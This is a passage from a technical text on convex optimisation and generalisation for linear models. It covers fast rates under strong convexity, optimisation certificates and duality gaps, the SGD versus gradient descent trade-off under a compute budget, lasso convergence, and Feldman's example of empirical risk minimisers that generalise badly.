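The penalised and constrained problems are closely related, but their guarantees concern different quantities. In the penalised problem, ρ is the gap between P_n(θ̂) and the minimum of P_n, and a statistical guarantee compares θ̂ with θ_λ, which generally differs from the θ* of the constrained problem. The penalty also makes P_n strongly convex, so for all a and b

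P_n(b) ≥ P_n(a) + ∇P_n(a)·(b − a) + (λ/2)‖b − a‖².

The function now lies above its tangent by at least a parabola, and its minimiser is unique.

The penalty implies only a loose limit on the weights. Any θ with P_n(θ) ≤ P_n(0) = log 2 satisfies ‖θ‖ ≤ √(2 log 2/λ), which is about 118 for λ = 10⁻⁴. With B = 118, the bound 2GBr/√n is 0.24, about twelve times its value for B = 10.

Sridharan, Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives*, used strong convexity to get a bound that shrinks faster with n. They assume a loss that is convex and G-Lipschitz in the score. For any a > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every θ of any length satisfies

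P(θ) − min P ≤ (1 + a)[P_n(θ) − min P_n] + 8(1 + 1/a)G²r²(32 + log(1/δ))/(λn).

The left-hand side is the population gap of the penalised objective, and the right-hand side is a multiple of the empirical gap plus a statistical term of order 1/(λn). With a = 1, a near-minimiser with tolerance ρ has a population gap of at most 2ρ plus the statistical term. A bound on the exact minimiser's risk would not have been enough, because strong convexity only guarantees that a near-minimiser is within √(2ρ/λ) of the exact one. For ρ = 10⁻³ and λ = 10⁻⁴, this distance is about 4.5, and the loss can change by up to the same amount over it.

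The improvement comes from applying the random-walk bound to a smaller ball. Suppose θ has population gap g. By strong convexity it lies within √(2g/λ) of θ_λ. The penalty is the same in P and P_n, so only the losses contribute to the deviation, and on a ball of that radius their expected deviation relative to θ_λ is at most 2Gr√(2g/(λn)). Hence, roughly,

g ≤ ρ + 2Gr√(2g/(λn)).

A large gap would need a large deviation, but the deviation grows only with the square root of the gap. Since c√g ≤ g/2 + c²/2 for any c, this gives g ≤ 2ρ + 8G²r²/(λn). The argument is incomplete because g depends on the sample and the radius has to be fixed in advance. Sridharan and colleagues fix this by sorting the parameters into groups whose gaps grow by factors of four and bounding all the groups together, which makes the constants larger.

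In the example 1/(λn) is 0.01, but with a = 1 and δ = 0.01 those constants bring the full statistical term to 5.9, far above 0.69, the level at which a guarantee is worthless. The plain bound of 0.24 is better at this sample size, and with λ fixed it stays better until n reaches hundreds of millions. The 1/(λn) result is useful mainly for showing how the error scales with n and λ.

### What the fast rate means for predictions

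The rate 1/(λn) applies to the penalised objective, while the firm cares about the loss. Comparing θ̂ with the best parameters of length at most B gives

F(θ̂) − F(θ*) ≤ (λ/2)B² + [P(θ̂) − min P].

The first term comes from the penalty and grows with λ, while the statistical term shrinks. The two balance, at order GBr/√n, when λ is of order Gr/(B√n), which is 10⁻⁴ in the example. So the fast rate for the objective gives a 1/√n rate for the loss, the same as in the constrained problem.

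The fast rate is still useful. When Sridharan and colleagues repeat the calculation with the ordinary uniform bound on a ball of radius √(2/λ), they get an excess loss of order (B²r²/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, that is 0.046 in the example, compared with 0.01 from the fast rate.

Balancing the terms requires knowing B, the length of a good parameter vector. If B is unknown, one can set λ to about r/√n, here 10⁻³, but the bound on the loss then increases by a factor of about B. In the example, the penalty term rises from 0.005 to 0.05.

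Sridharan and colleagues also simulated a support vector machine with 300 features, each uniform between −1.5 and 1.5. The label was the sign of the first feature when that feature was larger than 1 in absolute value, and a coin toss otherwise. With λ fixed at 0.8 and about 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the population gap of the objective fell roughly as 1/n and the excess loss roughly as 1/√n. The rates differ under a fixed λ because θ_λ minimises the penalised objective rather than the loss. The loss can therefore have a nonzero gradient at θ_λ, so a small error in the parameters changes the loss in proportion to the error, but changes the objective only in proportion to the square of the error.

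### Certifying and reaching a near-minimiser

Strong convexity also gives a simple test of near-optimality. In the inequality for P_n(b), minimise both sides over b. The right-hand side is smallest at b = a − ∇P_n(a)/λ, and substituting this value gives

P_n(a) − min P_n ≤ ‖∇P_n(a)‖²/(2λ).

The right-hand side is a certificate, a bound on the optimisation error that the firm can compute from its training data. For λ = 10⁻⁴, a gradient of length 0.00045 guarantees ρ ≤ 10⁻³. With the same gradient and a distance to the minimiser of up to 20, the earlier test for general convex functions would guarantee only ρ ≤ 0.009.

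The certificate leads directly to the speed of gradient descent. The logistic loss has curvature at most ¼ in the score, so P_n is L-smooth with L = r²/4 + λ. As in the least-squares section, a step of size η = 1/L lowers the objective by at least ‖∇P_n(θ_t)‖²/(2L). By the certificate the squared gradient is at least 2λ times the current gap, so

P_n(θ_{t+1}) − min P_n ≤ (1 − λ/L)[P_n(θ_t) − min P_n].

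Every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the gap, so the number of steps needed is about (L/λ) log(1/ρ), or roughly (r²/λ) log(1/ρ). Each thousandfold reduction in ρ adds the same number of steps.

Each step takes a lot of computation, however, because the gradient of P_n averages the gradients of all n losses. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient for one randomly chosen example, which equals the full gradient on average and takes 1/n of the computation. But at the minimiser the individual gradients average to zero without being zero themselves, so the iterates keep jumping around unless the step size shrinks, and shrinking it slows progress. Bach and Chizat give the number of steps as about r²/(λρ), which grows in proportion to 1/ρ instead of its logarithm.

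Variance-reduced methods remove most of this noise. They store the last gradient v_i computed for each example, together with the average v̄ of the stored gradients. At each step they pick an example i, compute its current gradient g_i and move against

g_i − v_i + v̄.

This equals the full gradient on average over i, as in SGD. As the parameters converge, g_i and v_i become nearly equal and cancel, so the noise vanishes and the step size can stay constant. For a linear predictor, the gradient of each loss is a number times Φ(x_i), so the method only stores one number per example. It needs about (n + r²/λ) log(1/ρ) single-example gradients in total.

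With n = 10⁶, r = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, and ignoring constants, these rates give the following numbers of single-example gradient evaluations:

| Method | ρ = 10⁻² | ρ = 10⁻³ | ρ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| SGD | 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| Variance reduction | 5 × 10⁶ | 7 × 10⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |

At ρ = 10⁻³, gradient descent passes over the data about 69,000 times, SGD ten times and variance reduction seven times. The computation for gradient descent grows with the product of n and r²/λ, while for variance reduction it grows only with their sum. SGD needs the least computation for a rough answer but falls far behind at high accuracy, so the choice depends on how small ρ should be. These comparisons ignore constants, which can change the order when methods are close. With L = r²/4 + λ and a starting gap of log 2, for instance, the guarantee for gradient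 descent falls to about 16,000 passes.

Gradient descent can be made faster. Nesterov's momentum, which adds a multiple of the previous move to each step, replaces the factor r²/λ with its square root, here 100 instead of 10⁴. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) showed that larger steps alone can have a similar effect. The paper assumes separable data, meaning that some θ gives every training example a score of the right sign, by a margin. With large steps, the objective first rises and falls erratically, then declines steadily. When λ is below about 1/n², the number of steps is of order 1/√λ, which matches momentum. For larger λ, including the value here, it is of order 1/λ^(2/3), which is about 460 instead of 10,000 before the logarithmic factor. The paper also constructs a dataset on which any constant step size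 that makes the objective fall at every step requires about 1/λ steps, up to logarithmic factors, so the temporary rises are part of the speed-up. The resulting 460 × 6.9 full gradients take about 3 × 10⁹ evaluations, still hundreds of times as many as SGD takes.

### The duality gap

The gradient certificate works from above, by limiting how far the objective can still fall. Another kind of certificate gives an explicit lower bound on the minimum. It starts from the fact that a convex function lies above each of its tangents. For the logistic loss, the tangent with slope −α in yu, where α is between 0 and 1, gives

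log(1 + e^(−yu)) ≥ h(α) − αyu, with h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α).

Choose a number α_i for each training example, replace each loss by its tangent, and keep the penalty. The result is a quadratic function of θ that lies below P_n everywhere. Its minimiser is

θ(α) = (1/(λn)) Σ α_iy_iΦ(x_i),

and its minimum value is

D(α) = (1/n) Σ h(α_i) − (λ/2)‖θ(α)‖².

So D(α) ≤ min P_n for every α, and the optimisation error of any θ is at most the duality gap P_n(θ) − D(α). The dual problem is to maximise D over α, and at its solution the gap P_n(θ(α)) − D(α) is zero.

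For a single late delivery with one feature equal to 1, and λ = 1, choosing α = 0.3 gives θ = 0.3, with P_n = 0.599 and D = 0.566. The minimum of P_n lies between these two values, so P_n at θ = 0.3 is at most about 0.033 above it. Choosing α = 0.4 narrows the range to between 0.59301 and 0.59302.

Dual coordinate ascent uses this directly by picking one example at a time and adjusting its α_i to increase D while holding the other dual variables fixed. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Dual Coordinate Ascent* (2014), a paper on spreading this computation over several machines, lists two practical advantages: the method has no step size to tune, and the duality gap can be used to decide when to stop.

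The duality gap also explains how quickly the method converges. A lemma in *Stochastic Dual Coordinate Ascent Methods for Regularized Loss Minimization* (2012) shows that each step raises D, on average, by an amount tied to the current gap. For smooth losses, *Accelerated Proximal Stochastic Dual Coordinate Ascent for Regularized Loss Minimization* (2013) uses this to show that the distance from D to its maximum shrinks by a constant factor per step. For the logistic loss, the factor is 1 − 1/(n + r²/(4λ)). With the constants included, about 2 × 10⁷ steps, or twenty passes over the million deliveries, guarantee an expected duality gap of 10⁻³. The firm can then compute the actual gap with one more pass instead of relying on this prediction.

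The constrained problem needs a different certificate, because its minimiser may lie on the edge of the ball, where the gradient of F_n is not zero. The tangent of F_n at θ̂ is a lower bound on F_n, and its lowest value in the ball occurs at the point of length B directly opposite the gradient. This gives

F_n(θ̂) − min F_n ≤ ∇F_n(θ̂)·θ̂ + B‖∇F_n(θ̂)‖,

where the minimum is over the ball. The right-hand side is zero at a minimiser on the edge, since the gradient there points straight back towards the centre or vanishes. 

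### Adding the two halves

For the constrained problem, the firm can run gradient descent and project the parameters back into the ball whenever they leave it. The standard guarantee for smooth convex functions, ρ ≤ B²/(2ηT), still holds. With η = 4, it gives ρ ≤ 10⁻³ after 12,500 steps. Adding the statistical bound,

E[F(θ̂)] − F(θ*) ≤ 2GBr/√n + ρ = 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021.

For the penalised problem, the corresponding guarantee with a = 1 is

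F(θ̂) − F(θ*) ≤ (λ/2)B² + 2ρ + 16G²r²(32 + log(1/δ))/(λn),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The penalty contributes 0.005 and the optimiser 0.002. The last term is of order 0.01 but has the large constant described above.

The two assumptions, a predictor linear in its parameters and a loss convex in the score, enter at different points:

| Step | Uses linearity | Uses convexity |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrisation | No | No |
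| Contraction | No | No |
| Random-walk bound, 2GBr/√n | Yes | No |
| Fast rate, 1/(λn) | Yes | Yes |
| Convergence rates and certificates | Yes, to make the objective convex in θ | Yes |

Linearity matters more, because both the statistical bound and the optimiser rely on it. If an objective is convex in θ but does not depend on a linear score, the optimiser's guarantees still hold, but the random-walk bound does not, and an exact minimiser can predict badly.

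## A linear model trained under a time limit, and how exactly to minimise

The guarantee for logistic regression combined a statistical error of 0.02 with an optimisation error of 0.001. These errors depended on the courier firm's choices to use a million deliveries and to run the optimiser until ρ was 10⁻³. In the same computing time, it could have used more deliveries and minimised the empirical risk less exactly. Bottou and Bousquet analyse this trade-off and find that a poor method for minimising the empirical risk can be the quickest way to a good predictor.

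### Three choices and two limits

Whoever trains the model chooses the class of predictors, the number of examples n and the tolerance ρ. The aim is to minimise the sum of the approximation, statistical and optimisation errors within limits on the available examples and computing time. Using only some of the available examples may let training finish in time.

| Increasing | Approximation error | Statistical error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
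|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the class | Falls | Rises | Varies | Rises |
| n | Unchanged | Falls | Varies | Rises |
| ρ | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |

Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the data run out before the training time does. The firm then uses every example and makes ρ negligible, so only the approximation and statistical errors matter. For an unpenalised piecewise-linear loss such as the hinge loss, training a linear model is a linear program. A strongly polynomial algorithm that OpenAI released in November 2026 can solve it exactly in a number of arithmetic steps that is polynomial in n and d, however many digits the data have. Huiberts describes the algorithm in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

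A problem is large-scale if training time runs out before the examples do. A larger optimisation tolerance ρ may then give better predictions, because it leaves time to process more examples. Whether a problem is large-scale or small-scale depends on which limit is reached first, so a dataset of any size can pose either kind.

### Matching ρ to the statistical error

The analysis keeps the class fixed. It assumes that the predictor is linear in its parameters, that inputs, outcomes and parameters are bounded, and that the loss is convex and twice differentiable. The expected excess risk, measured against the best predictor of any kind, is then at most

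c × [approximation error + ((d/n) log(n/d))^α + ρ],

where c is a constant and the exponent α lies between ½ and 1. The value ½ corresponds to a plain uniform-convergence bound. The value 1 holds for the squared loss, for example, and for some classification problems in which the inputs nearly determine the label. The constant also multiplies the approximation error, so the bound is most informative when the class contains a good predictor.

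If ρ equals the statistical term, their sum is twice the statistical term, so exact minimisation could at most halve the sum. If ρ is much larger, the optimisation error dominates and the extra examples are wasted. Bottou and Bousquet therefore let both terms shrink at the same rate, with ρ of the same order as the target error ε.

The target ε also determines n. Setting ((d/n) log(n/d))^α = ε and rearranging gives n = (d/ε^(1/α)) log(n/d). For small ε, log(n/d) is proportional to log(1/ε) to leading order, so n is of order (d/ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε).

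### Four algorithms

Bottou and Bousquet compare gradient descent, SGD and a second-order version of each. The second-order versions multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of F_n at its minimum. This makes the curvature equal in all directions. Bottou and Bousquet optimistically assume that H is known in advance.

The number of steps depends on two constants. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue of H divided by the smallest, λ_max/λ_min, where λ_min must be positive. The constant ν bounds the trace of CH⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients at the minimum. This trace measures gradient noise relative to curvature.

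The table omits constant factors. Its last column gives the time needed to reduce the excess risk to c × (approximation error + ε).

| Algorithm | Time per step | Steps to accuracy ρ | Time to accuracy ρ | Time to excess error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nd | κ log(1/ρ) | ndκ log(1/ρ) | (d²κ/ε^(1/α)) log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order gradient descent | d² + nd | log log(1/ρ) | (d² + nd) log log(1/ρ) | (d²/ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) |
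| SGD | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ρ | d²ν/ε |

For gradient descent, the last column follows by substituting ρ = ε and the required n into ndκ log(1/ρ):

(d/ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) × dκ log(1/ε) = (d²κ/ε^(1/α)) log²(1/ε).

One logarithm comes from the number of examples and the other from the number of steps.

For SGD, the number of steps comes from the gradient noise. With step size 1/(λ_min t) at step t, the noise leaves a variance of at most C_jj/(λ_min² t) in direction j, using the eigenvectors of H as axes. Multiplying by the curvature λ_j and summing gives an optimisation error of order

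Σ λ_jC_jj/(λ_min² t) ≤ (λ_max²/λ_min²) Σ (C_jj/λ_j)/t ≤ νκ²/t.

SGD therefore needs about νκ²/ρ steps, each taking time proportional to d. Setting ρ = ε gives the last column directly, because n does not appear in the formula.

SGD can therefore learn best even though it is the slowest to minimise the empirical risk accurately. As in logistic regression, it is far too slow to reach high accuracy, but the statistical error makes high accuracy unnecessary. Gradient descent also has to process all n examples at every step, and n grows as the target error ε shrinks. When α = ½, gradient descent's running time grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε for SGD.

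### One budget in numbers

Suppose the courier firm has effectively unlimited delivery records but only enough time to compute 10⁸ single-example gradients. It fits d = 100 parameters, and κ = 10.

The remaining constant is ν. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) shows that C equals H when the loss is minus the log-likelihood and the model matches the data distribution. Then CH⁻¹ is the identity matrix and ν = d, which is 100 here.

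We take α = 1, set all other constants to 1 and drop the logarithm from the statistical error, which leaves d/n. Gradient descent takes 10 log(1/ρ) steps, so the budget allows n = 10⁷/log(1/ρ) examples. The errors below are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| ρ | Examples used | Statistical error | Optimisation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2,170,000 | 0.46 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,090,000 | 0.92 | 1 | 1.92 |
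| 10⁻⁵ | 870,000 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 540,000 | 1.84 | 0.0001 | 1.84 |
| 10⁻¹² | 360,000 | 2.76 | 0.00000001 | 2.76 |

The best tolerance is 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of the statistical error. It is below the statistical error because gradient descent needs little extra time to gain accuracy. If the firm minimises to twelve digits instead, the total error more than doubles, because the firm has time to train on fewer than half as many examples.

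SGD takes 10⁸ steps and reaches ρ = νκ²/10⁸ = 10⁻⁴. It can use a new delivery at each step, so its statistical error adds nothing to this figure. Its total is 1 in the table's units, slightly better than gradient descent's. If α were ½, gradient descent's best total would be about 92, while SGD's would still be 1.

The slow rate probably exaggerates SGD's advantage. The analysis assumes positive curvature at the minimum, and under that assumption classical M-estimation theory gives a statistical error of order ν/n for large enough n. This corresponds to α = 1. With α = 1 and ν = d, which method does better depends on how κ compares with a logarithm. If κ were 100 instead of 10, gradient descent would reach a total of 10 and SGD only 100.

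But the factor κ² is a worst case. Suppose one eigenvalue of H is 100 times as large as the other 99, which are all equal, and C = H. The sum in the SGD calculation is then κ² + 99 = 10,099 instead of dκ² = 1,000,000. SGD's total falls to about 1, making SGD the better choice again.

Second-order gradient descent has a much lower total, about 0.03, if an oracle supplies H. Computing H from n examples takes about as long as d full gradients, and including that time raises the total to about 1.

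### Test error against training time

In an extended version of the paper, Bottou and Bousquet tested the argument on a text classification task with 781,265 training documents and 47,152 features. They compared SGD with specialised solvers for a linear support vector machine and for logistic regression, both with a ridge penalty.

| Loss | Optimiser | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
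| Hinge | SVMLight | 23,642 s | 6.02% |
| Hinge | SVMPerf | 66 s | 6.03% |
| Hinge | SGD | 1.4 s | 6.02% |
| Logistic | TRON, ρ = 10⁻² | 30 s | 5.68% |
| Logistic | TRON, ρ = 10⁻³ | 44 s | 5.70% |
| Logistic | SGD | 2.3 s | 5.66% |

TRON, a second-order method, can reach ten digits of optimisation accuracy in less than a minute, which SGD cannot do. But TRON is faster than SGD only at accuracies far higher than the one at which the test loss stops falling.

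Bottou and Bousquet also trained the model with conjugate gradients, a batch method, on random subsets of different sizes. After one second of training, the model predicted much better with 30,000 documents than with the full set. The best subset size depends on the time limit, and they had no way to guess it in advance. SGD on the full set reached the same test loss much faster and didn't require choosing a subset.

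Another experiment trained a model with 1,679,700 parameters to divide sentences into phrases. The standard optimiser took 4,335 seconds and SGD took 568 seconds. SGD's final training objective was 0.6% higher, yet the two models' test scores were 93.74% and 93.75%. The training set had only 106,978 phrases, far fewer than the number of parameters, so a bound based on d/n is useless. The result supports the advice to stop early, but the theory does not explain it.

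### Later refinements

Plain SGD takes fast steps, but its error includes the factor κ². Second-order SGD removes this factor, but each step takes d times as long. Bottou (2010) notes in *Large-Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent* that averaging the SGD iterates avoids both problems. Averaged SGD is asymptotically efficient after a single pass over the data, meaning that for large n its error matches that of the exact minimiser to leading order. In the courier example, its error would be about ν/10⁸ = 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of plain SGD's, if 10⁸ steps are enough for the asymptotic result to apply.

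The constant ν is therefore relevant to both questions. Thomas and colleagues point out that the trace of CH⁻¹ also appears in the Takeuchi information criterion, a 1976 formula that estimates the gap between test and training loss as this trace divided by n. When the model is wrong, the trace can differ from the number of parameters, d, which then becomes a poor guide to the gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro extended the budget analysis to penalised linear models in 2008 and, as Bottou and Bousquet report, again found SGD often preferable. When ρ is matched to the statistical error, a larger training set can reduce the time needed to reach a given total error, which is the inverse dependence in their title, *SVM Optimization: Inverse Dependence on Training Set Size*. Suppose the courier firm wants a total error of 2 × 10⁻⁴. With a million deliveries, the statistical error is half of this,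 leaving ρ = 10⁻⁴ and requiring 10⁸ SGD steps. With ten million, the statistical error is smaller, so ρ can be 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and about 5.3 × 10⁷ steps are enough, which nearly halves the training time.

Bottou and Bousquet left out the choice of class. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) includes it for a random-feature model, in which training adjusts only the linear weights on fixed random features. In the easier of two regimes, the excess loss with d features and n examples is of order

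n^(−(a−1)/a) + d^(1−a),

where a describes how quickly extra features help. Computing time is proportional to nd. Balancing the two terms means that n should grow as the power a/(a + 1) of the computing budget and d as the power 1/(a + 1). With a = 2, a thousand times as much computation should go into a hundred times as many examples and ten times as many features, and the excess loss falls tenfold.

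*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) also accounts for the computation used after training. In its linear model, the budget covers both training examples and repeated attempts at each prediction. Training also makes these attempts more productive, so over part of the range the best split shifts towards more training.

### Sparse regression with more parameters than examples

The budget analysis requires positive curvature in every direction. If d exceeds n, a linear model cannot satisfy this without a penalty, because some direction v has v·Φ(x_i) = 0 for every training example, so moving along v leaves the empirical risk unchanged.

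Agarwal, Negahban and Wainwright (2011) show in *Fast global convergence of gradient methods for high-dimensional statistical recovery* that gradient descent can still converge quickly if the true parameter vector θ* is sparse, with only s nonzero entries. They study the lasso, which minimises the squared loss subject to ‖θ‖₁ ≤ R, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters.

They replace strong convexity with restricted strong convexity. For all a and b,

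F_n(b) ≥ F_n(a) + ∇F_n(a)·(b − a) + (γ/2)‖b − a‖² − τ‖b − a‖₁².

Here γ is positive and, for normally distributed features, τ is of order (log d)/n. If b − a has s nonzero entries, then ‖b − a‖₁² is at most s‖b − a‖², so the last term removes little curvature when n is large compared with s log d. If b − a has many entries of similar size, the last term can cancel the curvature entirely, which allows for the flat directions.

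Gradient descent with projection onto the constraint set mostly avoids those directions. Suppose R = ‖θ*‖₁, and let θ be any point that satisfies the constraint. Changing entries of θ* that are zero increases the sum of absolute values, so changes to its nonzero entries must compensate. The change outside the s nonzero positions is therefore at most as large, in total absolute value, as the change inside them, and

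‖θ − θ*‖₁ ≤ 2√s ‖θ − θ*‖.

This holds for every iterate θ_t and for the exact minimiser θ_n. The triangle inequality then gives

‖θ_t − θ_n‖₁ ≤ 2√s (‖θ_t − θ_n‖ + 2‖θ_n − θ*‖).

While the iterate is far from θ_n, the first term on the right dominates and enough curvature remains. Once the iterate is much closer to θ_n than θ_n is to θ*, the other term can cancel the curvature, so further progress is no longer guaranteed.

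The resulting bound, which holds with high probability, is

‖θ_t − θ_n‖² ≤ q^t ‖θ_0 − θ_n‖² + c (s log d/n) ‖θ_n − θ*‖²,

where q is less than 1 and c is a constant. The distance shrinks geometrically until it is a small fraction of the statistical error ‖θ_n − θ*‖. If that fraction is 10%, the iterate is at most 10% further from θ* than the exact minimiser is. More optimisation could improve the guarantee only by this 10%, and Agarwal and colleagues see no point in continuing.

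In simulations with n = 2,500 examples and d = 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 parameters, the distance to the minimiser fell geometrically from the early steps onward, and ended far below the noise level. Convergence was slower for larger d. When n increased in proportion to s log d, the three curves nearly coincided, as the theory predicts.

Setting R = ‖θ*‖₁ requires knowing the ℓ₁ norm of the unknown parameter vector. A companion result for the penalised lasso only needs R to be at least that large, but the penalty must be strong enough to outweigh the noise. Similar results hold when θ* is only approximately sparse, and for low-rank matrices.

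The speed of convergence now depends on the sparsity of θ* and the distribution of the features, properties usually used to analyse statistical error. The lasso is still a convex problem, so the firm can compute a duality gap from its training data to certify that a solution is close to the minimum. But it cannot predict from those data alone how many steps it will need.

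## A convex problem whose exact minimiser can predict badly

Least squares, logistic regression and the lasso all use predictors that are linear in their parameters, and their statistical guarantees depend on this linearity. In some other convex problems, every near-minimiser of the empirical risk predicts badly, even though one pass of SGD over the same examples finds good parameters.

### Convex losses without a linear score

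Stochastic convex optimisation is the study of learning problems in which convexity is almost the only assumption. Each example z has a loss ℓ(θ; z) that is convex in θ and G-Lipschitz, here meaning that it changes by at most G times the distance θ moves. The parameter vector θ has length at most B. Logistic regression with bounded weights is a special case, in which the loss depends on θ only through the score θ·Φ(x). In general, the loss can be any convex, G-Lipschitz function of the whole vector. We take G = B = 1 unless stated otherwise.

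*Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) gave the first example in this setting where empirical risk minimisation fails. Suppose the courier firm keeps records with d columns, and a fair coin decides whether each entry is filled in or blank. The firm wants a vector θ of typical values, and its loss on a record is the distance between θ and the record, counting only the filled-in columns. If every true value is 0, then θ = 0 has no loss on any record. But if column j is blank in all n training records, the firm can change θ_j to 1 and the empirical risk stays at 0. A new record has column j filled in half the time, so this θ has a population risk of ½.

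A given column is blank in all n records with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so such a column is likely to exist only if the number of columns, d, is at least about 2ⁿ. That is 1,024 columns for ten records and more than 10³⁰ for 100 records. The example therefore left open whether the same failure could occur with a realistic number of parameters.

### Feldman's construction

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that d = 6n is enough. A d-dimensional space has only d columns, but it contains exponentially many directions that are far apart, and Feldman uses these in place of columns.

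A vector whose d entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d has length 1. Two such vectors picked at random are usually close to perpendicular. A counting argument shows that one can choose at least 2^(d/6) of them so that every two have an inner product of at most ½, and so are at least 60 degrees apart. Let W be this set of directions.

To generate an example, toss a fair coin for every direction in W and let V be the set of directions that came up heads. The loss is

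ℓ(θ; V) = max{½, the largest w·θ over all w in V}.

Each w·θ is linear in θ and changes by at most the distance θ moves. The maximum of such functions is convex and satisfies the same Lipschitz bound, so this is a valid problem.

At θ = w, where w is a direction in W, the loss is w·w = 1 if w is in V. Otherwise, every direction in V has an inner product of at most ½ with w, so the loss is ½. Each case has probability ½, so the population risk at w is ¾. The origin always has a loss of ½, the lowest possible value.

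With n ≤ d/6, the set W has at least 2ⁿ directions, and each is missing from all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that none is missing is at most (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), which is less than 1/e ≈ 0.37. So with probability at least 0.63, some direction is missing from all n examples. That direction exactly minimises the empirical risk but has an excess risk of ¼.

| Parameters | Empirical risk | Population risk |
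|---|---|---|
| The origin | ½ | ½ |
| A direction that appears in half the training examples | ¾ | ¾ |
| A direction missing from every training example | ½ | ¾ |

More data reduce the problem only gradually. Suppose each direction enters V with probability 2ε instead of ½. A given direction is then missing from the sample with probability about e^(−2εn), and a missing direction has an excess risk of ε. Since there are exponentially many directions, some are likely to be missing until n is of order d/ε. So once n exceeds d, the worst minimiser can still have an excess risk of order d/n.

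Feldman also shows that neither smoothing the loss nor adding an ℓ₁ penalty prevents the failure. Replacing each w·θ by the square of its excess over 7/8 makes the loss smooth, but a minimiser can still have an excess risk of 1/128. The failure also occurs in a version with only d/2 possible losses, each computable in time proportional to d rather than exponential time. This version labels every direction with a list of d/2 yes-or-no entries, using an error-correcting code to keep the directions apart, and loss number i involves the directions whose entry i is "yes". For any training sample, the list with "no" for the losses in the sample and "yes" for all others gives a direction that the sample misses.

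### Why linear predictors escape

The random-walk bound 2GBr/√n rules out this failure for every d when the predictors are linear with bounded weights and the loss is Lipschitz. The linear case differs in how many directions a single example involves.

For a linear predictor, the loss on an example depends on θ only through its component along Φ(x). Suppose every Φ(x) has length 1 and lies along one of d perpendicular axes. The probabilities of the axes add up to 1, so at most two can have probability ½, and neither of those is likely to be missing from 100 examples. Many rare axes may be missing, but an error on one of them seldom matters. θ could have errors on all the missing axes at once, but if it has length 1 and is spread evenly over about d axes, it gives a score of only about 1/√d on each. In Feldman's problem, each example involves about half of the 2^(d/6) directions in W, so all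 of them can be common and some are still likely to be missing by chance.

The proof for logistic regression used this property in the contraction lemma, which replaces the loss on each example with a single score. That replacement does not work for a maximum over exponentially many scores.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that most convex problems in ordinary prediction are linear. A classifier's loss falls with the score on positive examples and rises with it on negative ones. For the loss to be convex in θ in both cases, the score essentially has to be both concave and convex in θ, which makes it linear.

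Uniform convergence also gives useful bounds for linear predictors where other tools fail. One such tool bounds the gap between population and empirical risk in terms of how much a model's losses reveal about which examples it was trained on. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, studied a class of linear problems that includes logistic regression with a ridge penalty, with d at least of order n. For every sufficiently accurate method, there is a distribution on which standard bounds of this kind stay above a constant, although the true gap is at most of order 1/√n.

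### How much data makes every minimiser safe

The cruder grid argument still works for general convex losses and bounds the uniform deviation by order √(d/n), up to logarithms. Feldman's problem shows this rate cannot be improved, because among 2^(d/6) directions some appear in the sample noticeably less often than expected. But a large deviation somewhere in the ball does not imply a large deviation at a minimiser.

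Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the excess risk of every minimiser is at most of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithms. This matches Feldman's lower bound. For n = 10⁶, the rates are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| d | Uniform deviation | Worst minimiser | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |
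| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The proof looks at how far each loss lies above its own tangent at θ*:

q(θ; z) = ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ*; z) − ∇ℓ(θ*; z)·(θ − θ*).

Because the losses are convex, q is never negative. If they are also smooth and θ* is inside the ball, the tangents average to a flat line over the population, so the mean of q equals the excess risk of θ. Suppose that mean is at least 2ε. Because q is nonnegative and bounded, its average over n examples falls below ε with probability at most about e^(−εn), ignoring a constant in the exponent. For a quantity that could take either sign, the exponent would be of order ε²n. Carmon and colleagues compare this to telling two coins apart. It takes on the order of 100 tosses to distinguish a 1% chance of heads from a 2% chance, and on the order of 10,000 to distinguish 49% from 51%.

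A grid over the ball needs about (1/ε)^d points, so covering all of them requires εn to exceed d log(1/ε), which produces the d/n term. The 1/√n term comes from the tangents, whose average slope on the sample has length about 1/√n rather than exactly zero.

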